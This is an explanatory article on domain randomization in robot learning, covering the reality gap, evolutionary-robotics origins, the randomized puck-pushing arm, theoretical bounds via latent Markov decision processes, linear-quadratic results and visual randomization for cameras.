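# Domain randomization, environment diversity and the transfer of policies from simulation to reality

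## What separates a simulator from the real world, and what is domain randomization?

Domain randomization is a way of training robots and other agents in a simulator whose properties change at random. Before each practice run, the computer draws new values for quantities such as the weight of an object, the friction of a table or the colour of the light, and the robot's control program has to work under those conditions. Engineers do this because no simulator matches the real world exactly, and a program trained in only one simulated world often fails in the real one.

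The control program usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. For example, a robot arm might have to push a puck to a mark on a table. The state at any instant includes the arm's joint angles, the puck's position and the speed of everything that moves. An action is a command to the arm's motors. The transition dynamics (here, physics) determine the next state, and a reward function gives a score, which might be higher the closer the puck is to the mark. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. These five parts make up a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent has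 observed to its next action. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

A real arm never observes the full state. Its camera measures the puck's position with a slight error, and the arm has no sensor for the friction between the puck and the table. A partially observable Markov decision process models this by adding a set of possible observations and a sensor model that maps states to observations. The arm can use past pushes to estimate what it can't measure. If the last push sent the puck further than expected, the table is probably slippery, and the next push should be gentler. Formally, the policy acts on a belief, a probability distribution over states that the agent updates from its earlier observations and actions.

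### Why robots practise in simulation

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and a physical robot can only run them in real time. Nick Jakobi, a roboticist at the University of Sussex, cited a small wheeled robot that needed 65 hours to learn to drive without hitting things, about the simplest skill it could learn. Batteries also run flat, and someone has to return the robot to the start. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) warns that a half-trained controller can wreck the hardware or injure a bystander, especially early in training.

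A simulator removes most of this. Current ones run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the company Figure trained a walking policy this way in 2025, gathering years of simulated experience in a few hours, and then put the policy on a real robot with no changes. Using a policy in a new setting without further training there is called zero-shot transfer. Lee adds that the same strategy works less well for many other tasks.

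### The reality gap and the performance gap

People often speak of "the gap" between simulation and reality as if it were one thing. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, whatever policy runs in them. It has a dynamics part and a perception part:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

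$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

The gap between the simulator and the real world is an average over the situations *s* and actions *a* that occur in the real environment $\mathcal{M}_r$. For each situation and action, some function $D$ measures how much the simulator differs from the real world in what happens next ($T$) or what the sensors read ($O$).

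The performance gap belongs to one particular policy π. Write $J(\pi)$ for the discounted reward that π collects on average over an episode. Then

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\big|,$$

its score in the simulator minus its score in reality, with the sign dropped. The two gaps can come apart. A policy that corrects itself as it goes may score equally well in both worlds although the physics differ, which is why Aljalbout and colleagues hold that a perfect simulator is unnecessary as well as impossible.

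They go on to define the aim of transfer as making the performance gap as small as possible. Taken literally, that can't be right, because a policy that never touches the puck scores zero in both simulation and reality and so has no gap. A policy that succeeds in 70% of both simulated and real attempts also has a smaller gap than one that succeeds in 95% of simulated attempts and 75% of real ones, even though the latter is the better policy to deploy. The performance gap is useful for judging how far to trust a simulated score, but it is a poor objective by itself.

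The reality gap has many sources, and each tends to affect the robot differently. The table follows Aljalbout and colleagues' catalogue of these sources.

| Source | What the simulator leaves out | Symptom on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Surfaces deform, and friction changes with speed; simulators often assume point contacts and simple friction | Objects slip out of a grasp |
| Parameters | True masses and friction values are hard to measure and change over time | Movements overshoot or fall short |
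| Actuators | Real motors respond late, and their gears have play | Jerky, delayed or unstable motion, above all at speed |
| Communication | Messages arrive late or get lost | The robot freezes or slows down |
| Sensors | Real noise varies with motion, temperature and light; simulated noise is usually a fixed bell curve | The policy fails under noise it never met |
| Battery | Voltage drops under load and with age | Joints deliver less force than the policy counts on |
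| Wear and heat | Parts loosen and motors warm up | Performance drifts, vibrations appear |

Simulators tend to underestimate friction, according to Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, and the resulting motor commands can be too weak to start the robot moving. Simulators also differ from one another. Muratore's group moved a policy between two physics engines, Vortex and Bullet, and found notable differences even though both modelled only rigid bodies.

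Learning makes the differences between a simulator and the real world more harmful. Training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, and exploiting an error in the simulated physics may earn a lot of it. The better the training algorithm is at finding rewarding behavior, the more likely the policy is to depend on such an error.

### A new world for every episode

Domain randomization takes the reality gap as given and tries to stop the policy from depending on any one version of the simulator. Collect the adjustable properties of the simulator in a list of numbers ξ: masses, friction coefficients, delays, the position of the lamp. Choose a probability distribution p(ξ), most simply a range for each number. Then, at the start of every episode, draw a fresh ξ, set the simulator to it, let the policy act until the episode ends, and update the policy from the reward. Ordinary training maximizes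 the score $J(\pi,\xi)$ for one fixed ξ. Randomized training maximizes the average over the draws:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

The usual choice is to draw the simulator's parameters once per episode, though Muratore and colleagues admit that this lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. There is a reasonable practical argument for it. If the cubes in a stack changed size at every instant, they would drift apart or sink into one another, which no real stack does. Some methods add small random pushes at every time step, either in addition to the per-episode draw or instead of it.

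What to vary matters as much as how often to vary it. Visual randomization changes appearance, such as textures, backgrounds, lighting and camera position. Dynamics randomization changes the physics, including motor delay. Task variation changes what the agent has to do or where, such as the place of the mark on the table or the shape of the ground under a walking robot. One kind can't replace another. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, notes that visual randomization alone cannot fix a mismatch in dynamics. The kinds also differ in whether unrealistic variation helps. Colour patterns that exist on no real object have made object detectors more robust, but nobody has found a use for absurd physics, such as bodies with negative mass, which mostly makes the simulation unstable.

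Three other remedies start from real measurements. System identification estimates the real system's parameters and sets the simulator to match. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a study of robot hands, drove each joint with wave-shaped commands, recorded how it moved, replayed the same commands in simulation, and picked the stiffness and damping that made the two recordings agree. Domain adaptation addresses the mismatch between simulated and real data, typically images, without changing the simulator. One method, described by Liu and David in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026), alters simulated images to resemble real ones. Another, used in *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), retrains the part of the system that interprets camera images on a small batch of real pictures. Fine-tuning continues training on the real robot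 after transfer, which requires real trials. Plain domain randomization has the major advantage of needing no data from the target robot. Its drawback, according to *FADA* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, is that broad randomization often yields an overly cautious policy that is not specialized to the particular robot. Engineers therefore combine the methods. *AdaDexTrack*, for example, also randomized the mass, friction and bounciness of the objects.

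### Origins in evolutionary robotics

The idea behind domain randomization is older than deep learning. In the early 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics evolved robot controllers instead of training them by reinforcement learning. A program generated many small neural networks, scored each on a task, and recombined and mutated the best. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Researchers proposed adding noise to the simulator to mask its errors. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* recounts an early finding that too much noise worked better than too little.

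Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey complicated that with their 1995 experiments in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They built a careful simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under six centimetres across, and evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and seeking light under three conditions: no noise, noise at the level measured on the real robot, and twice that level. Then they loaded the controllers onto the robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Obstacle avoidance averaged 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise; light seeking averaged 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. Each average came from only five runs, and the experimenters did the scoring themselves, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

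Without noise, one controller circled the simulated arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. Real wheels never turn that precisely, and the robot, whose network ignored the sensors on one side, ran into things. With double noise, a light-seeking controller came to depend on the noise. When it faced the lamp squarely, both its light sensors read slightly too low to drive the wheels, but random jolts in the simulator kept lifting the readings over the threshold. The real robot had fewer jolts and stayed in place, jittering from side to side.

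*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) attributes this to the extra noise being present in every trial, so that a controller could rely on it as on any other fact about its world. The solution was to change conditions between trials as well as within them. Jakobi divided a simulation into the features that the behaviour needs and those that are there only because the program has to contain something. The needed features should vary a little, so that controllers tolerate modelling errors. The other features should vary so much that a controller can score well every time only by ignoring them. Jakobi argued that a simulation built properly in this way can be crude, and he called it a minimal simulation.

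His test was a memory task in which a Khepera drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on one side, and must turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulation, about 300 lines of code, had no junction, only two straight corridors. At the end of the first, the virtual robot jumped into the middle of the second. Sensors pointing to where the junction would have been, behind the robot, returned high values in some trials and low or random values in others. Between trials, the corridor's width varied from 13 to 23 centimetres, its length from 40 to 60 centimetres, and the robot's starting angle by up to 22.5 degrees either way. Random offsets to the wheel speeds also made the robot veer. Evolving the network took about four hours on a workstation of the day; the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. The evolved network turned correctly in all 60 real trials,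 including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in training. However, this was only one network, on a small robot that is unusually easy to simulate.

Jakobi also saw the limit. With too much variation, no controller that works reliably evolves at all.

Muratore and colleagues treat this work as an ancestor of domain randomization and say that recent methods differ by manipulating the simulator's parameters directly. That distinction seems a little ungenerous, since corridor widths and wheel offsets are simulator parameters too. The learning methods did change in 2016 and 2017. Deep networks could take in camera images and control jointed arms. Sadeghi and Levine showed with an indoor drone, and Tobin and colleagues with an object detector, that training on randomized images could carry over to real cameras.

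### The puck, with 95 things varied

The best-known early demonstration of dynamics randomization came in October 2017, when Xue Bin Peng and colleagues trained an arm to push a hockey puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 properties, according to OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation*, including the mass of each link of the arm, the friction and damping of the puck, the height of the table, the delay between actions and the noise in the observations. Although the policy trained only in simulation, it performed about as well on the physical arm, moving the puck to the target from random starting positions. It also kept working when the calibration was considerably off.

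Peng and colleagues used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one moment to the next. Feed-forward networks, which have no such memory, failed at the task because it was only partially observable. Friction differed from episode to episode and no sensor measured it, so a good push depended on how the puck had responded to the previous ones. The LSTM could use its memory of those responses to adjust its pushes without changing its weights. Randomizing the dynamics made training about three times slower.

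In 2017 this was a research result about one robot arm and one puck. By 2026, *FADA* called domain randomization standard in humanoid walking and whole-body control, and attention at that year's Conference on Robot Learning had shifted to finer work with the hands. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's account of the meeting, lists aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small components among the tasks that robots now practice in simulation. These tasks depend almost entirely on contact, which simulators still model only roughly.

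## Why should training in many simulated worlds help in the one real world?

The arm that pushed the hockey puck practised on many simulated tables but never on the real one, and it isn't obvious why that worked. Randomized training maximizes average performance over simulated worlds, and a policy with a good average can still do terribly in one particular world, such as the real one. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, found conditions that limit how badly such a policy can do in the real world.

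### A set of worlds with the real one in it

Chen and colleagues treat the simulator as a set of worlds, one of which is the real one. Each world is a Markov decision process with the same states, actions and rewards but its own transition dynamics, because friction, wind or motor delay differs. Training can use any of these worlds for any length of time, but without information about which one is real.

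An episode lasts H steps, a number called the horizon. Write $J_m(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy π collects on average over an episode in world m, and $J_m^*$ for the most that any policy could collect there. The sim-to-real gap is then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=J^*_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

Both terms are real-world scores, so the policy that never touches the puck no longer looks good. Its sim-to-real gap equals the full reward available. The same subtraction in any world m gives the policy's loss, or regret, in that world.

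Domain randomization now becomes a latent Markov decision process. In the definition that Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, give, chance picks one of M worlds at the start of each episode, the agent stays in that world until the episode ends, and nobody tells it which world it is in. If all worlds are equally likely, ideal randomized training returns

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}J_m(\pi).$$

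Chen and colleagues assume that training finds this policy, by whatever algorithm, and ask how large its gap can be.

### Why the policy needs a memory

Suppose a robot faces a lever. In world A pushing the lever scores a point, in world B pulling it does, and the wrong move scores nothing. An episode has 100 steps. The lever looks the same in both worlds, so the state never shows which world this is. (Here the rewards differ between worlds. Chen and colleagues keep them fixed for simplicity but note that their results extend easily to this case.)

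A policy without memory can only push with some probability p. Its expected score is 100p in A and 100(1−p) in B, while a perfect policy would score 100 in either. Its losses in the two worlds add up to 100, so it loses at least 50 points in one of them. Randomized training can't help choose p, because every p has the same average score of 50. Always pushing does as well on average as any other choice, but it loses all 100 points if the real world is B.

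A policy that can remember whether its first move scored can push once, then keep pushing if that earned a point or pull for the remaining 99 steps if it didn't. It loses nothing in A and one point in B. Its average score is 99.5, so randomized training should favor it.

Clues are rarely this clean. In general the agent can keep a belief $b_t(m)$, the probability at step t that it is in world m, and revise it after each step:

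$$b_{t+1}(m)=\frac{b_t(m)\,T_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_m(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{k} b_t(k)\,T_k(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_k(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

$T_m$ is the probability of the next state in world m, and $R_m$ is the probability of the reward in that world. The update gives more weight to worlds in which the observed outcome was likely. In the lever example, a single push moves the belief from one half to certainty. A network with memory can learn something that serves the same purpose without computing this formula, as the LSTM that pushed the puck apparently did.

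Memory can help even a policy that never works out which world it is in. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with a single number x as the state and a correction u as the action:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a=1.1\ \text{ or }\ a=-1.1$$

Without control, x grows without limit in both worlds. A memoryless linear controller sets $u_t=kx_t$, so each step multiplies x by a+k, and x shrinks to zero only if a+k lies between −1 and 1. That requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1 when a = 1.1 and between 0.1 and 2.1 when a = −1.1, so no single k works in both worlds. The rule $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous state instead of the current one, stabilizes both. Without control, two steps multiply the state by a² = 1.21 in either world, so a correction based on $x_{t-1}$ has the right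 sign in both.

### How a good average limits the damage

The core of Chen and colleagues' theory is a short lemma. Suppose there is some careful policy $\hat\pi$ that loses at most C in each of the M worlds. Then the randomization optimum loses at most MC in any of them, including the real one. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})\ \le\ \sum_{m}\big[J_m^*-J_m(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})\big]\ \le\ \sum_{m}\big[J_m^*-J_m(\hat\pi)\big]\ \le\ MC.$$

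The left-hand inequality holds because no policy can beat the best achievable score, so no loss is negative and the loss in one world can't exceed the sum over all of them. The middle one holds because $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ has the highest total score of any policy, and therefore the lowest total loss. The last one holds because the sum contains M losses of at most C each.

With the lever, C is 1 and M is 2, so the lemma allows a loss of 2 points. The true figure is 1.

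The lemma needs the factor M because a policy with the lowest average loss can still do badly in one world. Suppose a careful policy loses 5 points in each of ten equally likely worlds, while a bold one loses nothing in nine worlds and 49 points in the tenth. Randomized training picks the bold policy because its average loss is only 4.9. If the tenth world is the real one, the robot loses 49 points, just under the lemma's limit of 50. When the worlds aren't equally likely, the same argument replaces M with one over the probability of the real world.

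The lemma is useful because it doesn't require knowing what the trained network does. If we can design, on paper, one policy that performs tolerably in every world, its guarantee also applies to the trained policy.

### How much the policy can lose

When the worlds differ clearly, the careful policy works by elimination. Chen and colleagues require that any two worlds have some state and action after which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ in total. The policy takes two candidate worlds, goes to the state where these probabilities differ most, repeats the action that distinguishes them many times, and discards the world that fits the results worse. With M worlds, only one remains after at most M−1 rounds, and the policy then follows the best strategy for that world.

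The fastest route to the telling state depends on which world this is, which the policy does not yet know, so it tries each candidate world's route in turn for 2D steps. D is the diameter, meaning that in every world some route leads from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. The true world's route therefore reaches the telling state within 2D steps at least half the time.

When some worlds are too alike to tell apart, the careful policy acts as if it were in the most rewarding world it has not ruled out, and keeps comparing the predictions for that world with what happens. While the predictions hold, it collects about as much reward as that world would give, so it loses little. When the accumulated errors exceed what chance would explain, it rules out that world and moves to the next most rewarding one.

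Multiplying these policies' losses by M gives the bounds for randomized training. S is the number of states.

| Set of worlds | Upper bound on the gap, up to a constant | Loss per step as H grows |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, every pair separated by δ | $D M^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4$ | Falls almost as fast as 1/H |
| Finite, no separation | $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ | Falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{H}$ |

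*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightened the bound for separated worlds to order $M^3\log(MH)$, though the paper is mainly about ranges fitted to real data.

Chen and colleagues prove that any policy, however much memory it has, suffers a loss of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ on some set of M worlds. The hard cases are worlds whose rewards differ by about $1/\sqrt{H}$ per step. A policy needs the whole episode to tell them apart, and a wrong guess loses $1/\sqrt{H}$ at each of the H steps, or $\sqrt{H}$ in total. This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on H, but not on M.

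A loss of $\sqrt{H}$ would be 100 points over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, but the other factors in the bounds can make them much larger. For example, with ten worlds, a diameter of 10, at most one point per step and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound for worlds without separation exceeds $H$ until the episode is about 1.7 million steps long, or more than nine hours at 50 motor commands a second. No policy could lose more than $H$ points, so the bound is uninformative for shorter episodes. The bounds therefore explain why a policy that adapts early can do well over a long episode, but they can't predict the score of any actual robot.

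Real simulators draw friction from a continuous range, which makes the set of worlds infinite and the probability of drawing exactly the real one zero. Chen and colleagues therefore count near misses. Let ν(ε) be the probability of drawing a world within distance ε of the real one, and suppose that scores change by at most L times the distance between nearby worlds. The bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})\ \lesssim\ \frac{D\sqrt{d\,H\log(H\cdot\mathcal N)}}{\nu(\varepsilon)}+L\varepsilon,$$

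where d and $\mathcal N$ measure how complicated the set of worlds is. A larger ε makes near misses more common but raises the second term.

*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), a sequel by some of the same researchers, objects that ν(ε) is almost always small in continuous problems. A rough calculation supports this. The puck experiment randomized 95 properties. If each had to fall in an interval around its true value one tenth as wide as its range, ν would be 10⁻⁹⁵. Most of the 95 surely don't need to match that closely, and a sensible distance would ignore the ones that don't matter. Still, the bound gives no reason to randomize more parameters, and some reason not to.

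### What the guarantee takes for granted

The theory assumes that the real world lies in the set of simulated worlds. Practice violates this premise more plainly than any other, since no friction setting makes simulated rigid bodies deform like rubber. The theory can easily allow for a near miss. If every policy scores within η points of its real score in some world of the set, the gap grows by at most 2η. But small errors in the physics accumulate over an episode, so η can be large when H is large. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the case of a wrong model as an open problem. They also observe that robustness to wrong models is a key explanation for the method's success in robotics, so the theory leaves out much of what engineers use randomization for.

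The agent also has to be able to reach every state again. Chen and colleagues show why with an example that amounts to a row of M doors. One door leads to a room that gives a point at every step, the others lead to empty rooms, and no room has an exit. The reward is behind a different door in each world. The best a policy can do is guess, and with probability 1−1/M it guesses wrong and loses almost H points. Memory doesn't help because the first clue comes after the only decision. Chen and colleagues consider it natural in robotics to assume that states can be reached again, because moving an arm back to an earlier position takes constant time. That is fair for an arm above a table but less so for a humanoid on a staircase.

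Training in many simulated worlds can prepare a policy for the real one only if scores vary smoothly near the real world, so that what works in similar worlds also works there. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample without this smoothness, in which the robot chooses between two actions at each step. The first always earns half a point, while the second earns a full point in one odd world and less than a quarter of a point in every other. For an episode of 100 steps, they use 405 worlds. Trying the second action once loses more than a quarter of a point in each of 404 worlds, or more than 101 points in total, and can gain at most 50 points in the odd one. The optimal policy under domain randomization therefore never tries it. If the odd world is the real one, the robot collects only 50 of a possible 100 points, and this loss grows in proportion to the episode length H.

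The example also shows a small mistake in the theorem. Chen and colleagues require smoothness only for the trained policy's score, which meets the condition because it is 50 points in all 405 worlds. But the best achievable score jumps between worlds, so the condition has to cover both scores.

Finally, training has to find the optimal policy, which is infeasible in general. Kwon and colleagues prove that a learner needs a number of episodes exponential in M even to come close. Their lower bound applies to a learner that has to discover the worlds by trial and error. A simulator's owner knows all the worlds, but computing the exact optimum is still PSPACE-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist. Even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. That policy is guaranteed only 1/M of the optimal score, and in the lever example, with two worlds, it gets barely more than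 that, scoring 50 points against an optimum of 99.5.

The lemma extends to imperfect training. If the trained policy's average score falls η short of the optimum, the same proof gives a bound of M(C+η). In the worst case, the shortfall is M times as large in the real world, so a small average shortfall in simulation may become a large one on the robot.

### Average case or worst case

Several of these troubles come from maximizing an average. Robust control, an older branch of engineering, prepares for the worst case instead. Hu and colleagues study a version that picks the policy whose largest loss over the set is as small as possible:

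$$\pi_{\mathrm{RT}}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{m}\ \big[J_m^*-J_m(\pi)\big]$$

Worst-case training removes the lemma's factor M, because if some policy loses at most C in every world, then the policy with the smallest worst loss does too. In the ten-world example, this objective leads to the careful policy, which caps the loss at 5 points instead of 49. In the two-action example, if rewards are free of noise, the resulting policy tries the doubtful action and loses less than half a point in any world. For linear systems with noisy sensors, Hu and colleagues prove an upper bound of order $\sqrt{H}$ on the gap, with a matching lower bound. Their upper bound does not involve dividing by the probability of sampling near the real world. They still assume that the real world is in the set and is stable when left alone. They suggest using worst-case training where domain randomization performs poorly.

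The worst case needs to be measured by loss rather than raw score, because a weak arm with a heavy object scores badly whatever the policy does. Training to maximize the worst raw score would focus on that combination, even though the loss there is small because no policy could do much better.

Training for the worst case makes the policy cautious. It scores 5 points lower in each of nine worlds to guard against the tenth, which may not exist outside the simulator. The worst case is also harder to compute. Averaging over randomized worlds needs only random draws and ordinary gradient steps, which is probably the main reason robotics settled on it.

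### When the training worlds are only a sample

Chen and colleagues assume that training can use the whole set of worlds. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, study training on only some of them and conclude that this introduces hidden information even into problems that seem to have none.

They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can follow a hand-drawn map at the entrance, which shows where the otters are, or peek through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reinforcement learning teaches it to use the map. In a new zoo it may misread the drawing. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better by peeking, even though peeking was worse in every zoo it trained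 in.

The map determines the answer, so strictly speaking the robot observes everything. But it doesn't know how to read maps in general, because many reading rules fit the training zoos equally well. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this ignorance as an epistemic POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden part is what the agent doesn't know). They start with a prior probability for each possible world and update it on the evidence from training. Each episode draws one world from the updated distribution, and the agent acts in it without being told which. If the prior is right, a policy's average score in this problem equals its expected score at test time.

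This too is a latent Markov decision process, and the best policy generally needs memory. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which an agent guesses the label of a clothing picture until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to give one fixed answer per picture. On new pictures, it was either right on the first guess or repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely. Versions that switched to random guessing after an error, or tried the labels in order of confidence, did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

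For example, an agent may assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to a picture's two possible labels. If it eliminates wrong answers as it guesses, it loses 0.2 points on average. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random with odds proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, here two to one, and loses 0.8 points on average. An agent that always gives the likelier label has a one in five chance of losing points without limit.

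To apply the idea, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the available worlds and penalized each for departing from a combination of all four. They tested this on Procgen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates, with 200 levels for training. The method clearly beat a standard algorithm, PPO, on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. When the maze game had only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy. The new method avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely represent everything the agent might not know.

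An advantage of domain randomization is that a simulator can supply new worlds indefinitely. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) found that, for linear systems, drawing new systems at every training step gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed batch. They also proved that, with suitable settings, drawing new systems reaches the best possible controller. This solves the problem of training on too small a sample, but it doesn't help when the real world lies outside the simulated range.

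### What linear systems have added

Since 2025, much of the new theory has concerned the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard test problem in control engineering. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, plus noise. The controller tries to minimize the sum of the squares of the state and the command over time, which means keeping the state near zero with small commands. The best controller for a known system is also known, so researchers can measure exactly how much worse a controller performs when it is designed without full knowledge of the system.

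Fujinami and colleagues suppose that an engineer estimates a real system's coefficients from N experiments. The engineer can then treat the estimate as exact (certainty equivalence), guard against the worst system in a region around it (robust control), or aim for the best average performance over that region (domain randomization). Treating the estimate as exact is risky when data are scarce. In one of their examples, the real system multiplies the state by 1.05 at each step, the estimate is 1.01, and large commands are heavily penalized. The controller designed for the estimate subtracts only 0.0424 from the true factor. That leaves 1.0076, so the state still grows without limit. Robust control over a suitable range containing 1.05 would have stabilized the system.

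With plenty of data, the extra cost falls in proportion to 1/N for all three methods, but the constants differ. Domain randomization matches certainty equivalence, which is known to achieve the best possible rate. The bound for robust control is larger because it weights errors in every unknown coefficient as heavily as the error that raises the cost most. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this difference is real.

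Their simulations of a system with three state variables, repeated 500 times, agreed with this. Randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed, and randomization then improved faster than robust control. Randomization's advantage with little data remains unproved. Fujinami and colleagues couldn't rule out that a controller trained over a wide region does well in most of it but very badly near the true system, like the sacrificed world in Chen and colleagues' lemma.

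Other work examines whether ordinary training finds the optimum. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025), Fujinami, Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the best controller for a sampled set of systems, provided the systems are similar enough. The constants in this condition imply that the coefficients of any two systems may differ by at most 0.000002, which would leave little point in randomizing. The 2026 paper with the ±1.1 example extends the proof to controllers with memory, and finds a starting point by gradually lengthening the memory during training. It also requires similar systems, and Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may exclude sets of systems that one controller could stabilize. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents a different algorithm that keeps every sampled system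 stable and lowers the average cost at each iteration.

Robots are nonlinear, and their motor commands vary continuously. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a pole balanced on a cart, states that all known bounds on the gap for domain randomization assume a finite number of actions. This overlooks the 2025 linear-quadratic result, which allows continuous commands but takes its randomization range from experiments on the real system. The statement still implies that no bound was known for a nonlinear robot with continuous commands and no real data, the setting in which engineers mostly use the method.

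## How does varying simulated images prepare a policy for a real camera?

Most of the theory above deals with hidden physics, which a policy has to work out from experience and adjust to. With camera images, the policy has to learn to ignore visible details that don't matter to the task, such as the colour of a tablecloth. Visual randomization teaches this by showing the network many thousands of similar scenes with different surfaces, lights and viewpoints.

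### How the images vary

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to find a geometric object, such as a cube or a cone, on a table. For each training image, their program went through these steps:

1. Put the object at a random place on a simulated table, along with up to ten other objects as distractors.
2. Cover the objects, table, floor, robot and background with random patterns, each a plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a checkerboard.
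3. Place a random number of lights at random positions and angles, with random highlights.
4. Move the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around its approximate real position, turn it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and change its field of view by up to 5%.
5. Render the image, add random noise, and record the object's true coordinates, which the simulator knows exactly.

The network took the image and returned three coordinates for the object's position, and training reduced the squared distance between these and the true coordinates. The simulated table always had the same height, so in practice the network had to find a position on a flat surface. Ordinary motion-planning software then moved the arm to the object.

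Other networks turn the image directly into a motor command. Their designers have to decide whether to randomize the scene's appearance once per episode or at every frame.

Changing the simulated scene differs from data augmentation, which can only alter an image after the simulator has produced it (*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, 2020). Moving a simulated lamp also moves the shadows, but brightening a finished image does not. Current systems often combine the two methods. *AnyViewDex* (2026), a study of robot hands, varies lighting, textures and surface materials in the scene, then swaps backgrounds and shifts colours in the rendered images.

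### Why the network learns to ignore what varies

Suppose a network estimates an object's position y from two numbers in the image: s, which depends on where the object's outline appears, and c, the colour of the table. Its estimate is

$$\hat y = w_s s + w_c c + b.$$

If the table has the same colour $c_0$ in every training image, training doesn't constrain the weight $w_c$, because the constant $b$ can cancel its effect. But if the real table has colour $c_1$, every estimate shifts by $w_c(c_1-c_0)$.

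Now draw the colour at random, independently of the object's position. The average squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w_s s-b')^2\big]+w_c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c),$$

where b′ is b plus the average contribution of the colour. Any weight on colour now adds to the error, so training drives $w_c$ to zero. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states the general version. If an image depends on relevant properties x and irrelevant properties e, and the correct answer is independent of e, then minimizing the average loss over random draws of e encourages predictions that ignore e. Jakobi's minimal simulations of the 1990s applied the same principle to corridors and sensor readings.

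The argument covers only the colours and patterns that the program draws. A deep network is far more flexible than this formula, and could learn to ignore checkerboards while still reacting to wood grain. Anything that stays constant in training also remains available as a cue. Tobin's detector could rely on the table's fixed height to convert a position in the image into a position on the table, and a higher table would then make its estimates wrong. Randomization can also remove useful information. That detector identifies its target only by shape and size, so it can't tell a red cube from a blue one.

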